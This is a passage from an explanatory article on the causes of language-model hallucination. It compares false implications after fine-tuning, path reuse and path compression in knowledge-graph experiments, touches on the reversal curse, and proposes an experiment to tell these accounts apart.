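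*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) suggests that the strength of the tendency also depends on how the model represents a fact before fine-tuning, which the one-layer theory omits. It studies inferences based on statistical rules that aren't always true, and finds that some facts support them while others don't, even if the model can recall both. Facts that were linearly readable from the model before fine-tuning supported new inferences better. Linear readability predicted success better than recall did, and it remained predictive after controls for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject occurs.

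### Two causes of reasoning errors

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucinations to two processes that dominate at different stages of training. The paper represents knowledge as a graph whose nodes are people or other entities and whose links are the relations between them. To answer a question, a model has to find a path from one node to another.

In path reuse, a model follows a link it remembers even though the prompt doesn't allow that link. Dai and colleagues trained small transformers on parts of a ten-node graph. Each prompt listed the available links and asked for a path using only those. The models learned the whole graph first, and early in training they often gave paths that existed in the graph but not in the prompt. Models trained on 20% of the possible examples later learned to use only the listed links, but those trained on 0.1%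 kept making these errors however long training continued.

In path compression, a model skips a step. If David knows John and John knows Kim, the model may state that David knows Kim. In the experiments, the prompts gave only the start and end of a path through a graph of 1,000 nodes, so the models had to rely on memory. Accuracy fell with further training, from 97.0% at epoch 7 to 83.1% at epoch 49 in a graph with 100 loosely connected communities, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in one with ten dense communities. Many of the errors skipped the nodes that connect two communities.

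Dai and colleagues propose that the models confuse nodes that often occur on the same path with nodes that have a direct link. In their simplified account, the predicted probability mixes one-step and two-step moves:

P(next node) = λ1 × P(one step) + λ2 × P(two steps)

Suppose David has links to four people, and each of them has two outgoing links, one of which leads to Kim. A random one-step move from David reaches each of the four with probability 1/4, and a two-step move reaches Kim with probability 1/2. If the model weights these probabilities by λ1 = 0.6 and λ2 = 0.4 respectively, each true neighbour gets 0.15 and Kim gets 0.20, so the model's most likely answer is a link that doesn't exist.

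This mixture is an assumption. The errors fit it, but Dai and colleagues didn't identify the two terms inside a trained model or change one of them to see whether the errors disappeared. They also found the same skipping in models trained on short stories generated from paths between 500 people, so the skipping isn't limited to sequences of node numbers.

### Do the two accounts explain the same errors?

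The errors differ in what the model gets wrong and when this should happen:

| | False implication | Path reuse | Path compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Raul codes in Java because he lives in Paris | The model uses a remembered link that the prompt excludes | David knows Kim, although he only knows John, who knows Kim |
| What training contained | Raul and Java each occurred with Paris, but never together | The link itself | David and Kim on the same path, without a direct link |
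| When it should occur | After a few examples of the association | Early in training, or with little data | Late in training |

Path reuse is the least similar to a false implication, because the remembered link is real and the model wrongly ignores the prompt. Path compression is closer, since in both cases the model turns an association into a claim that the data don't support. But David and Kim occur together in training, whereas Raul and Java are connected only through Paris. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the same change in the weights also strengthens both true and false implications, whereas in path compression, correct answers become rarer as the shortcuts become more common.

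The reversal curse is one failure that both accounts are meant to explain. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model at first represents the reverse relation through intermediate steps, which compression later removes. This seems to imply that reversal works better early in training. Ma and colleagues trained a model only on the forward relation, and its reversal accuracy stayed near zero throughout. This is some evidence against compression as the cause, although they fine-tuned a pretrained model and Dai and colleagues were describing training from scratch.

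Other hallucinations fit neither account well. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, once they have learned them, may make more errors about facts they already knew. Forgetting where someone else lives is a different error from inferring something false about Raul. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) attributes some errors to fine-tuning data that cover too few kinds of relation, which leaves the model unable to retrieve facts it has stored.

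The proposed common cause therefore covers true and false implications about newly learned subjects, not hallucination in general. Describing all these errors as products of next-token prediction would not distinguish them from nearly everything else a language model does.

A single experiment could compare the accounts more directly. Researchers could train models on a graph made up of communities, giving an attribute for only a few members of each. In some communities all the members would have the attribute, while in others those few would share it only by coincidence. The researchers would then vary weight decay and measure correct implications, accidental implications and skipped links throughout training. If the theory based on the nuclear norm extends to these models, the two kinds of implication should strengthen and weaken together. If the skipped links did not change with them,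 they would need a separate explanation.
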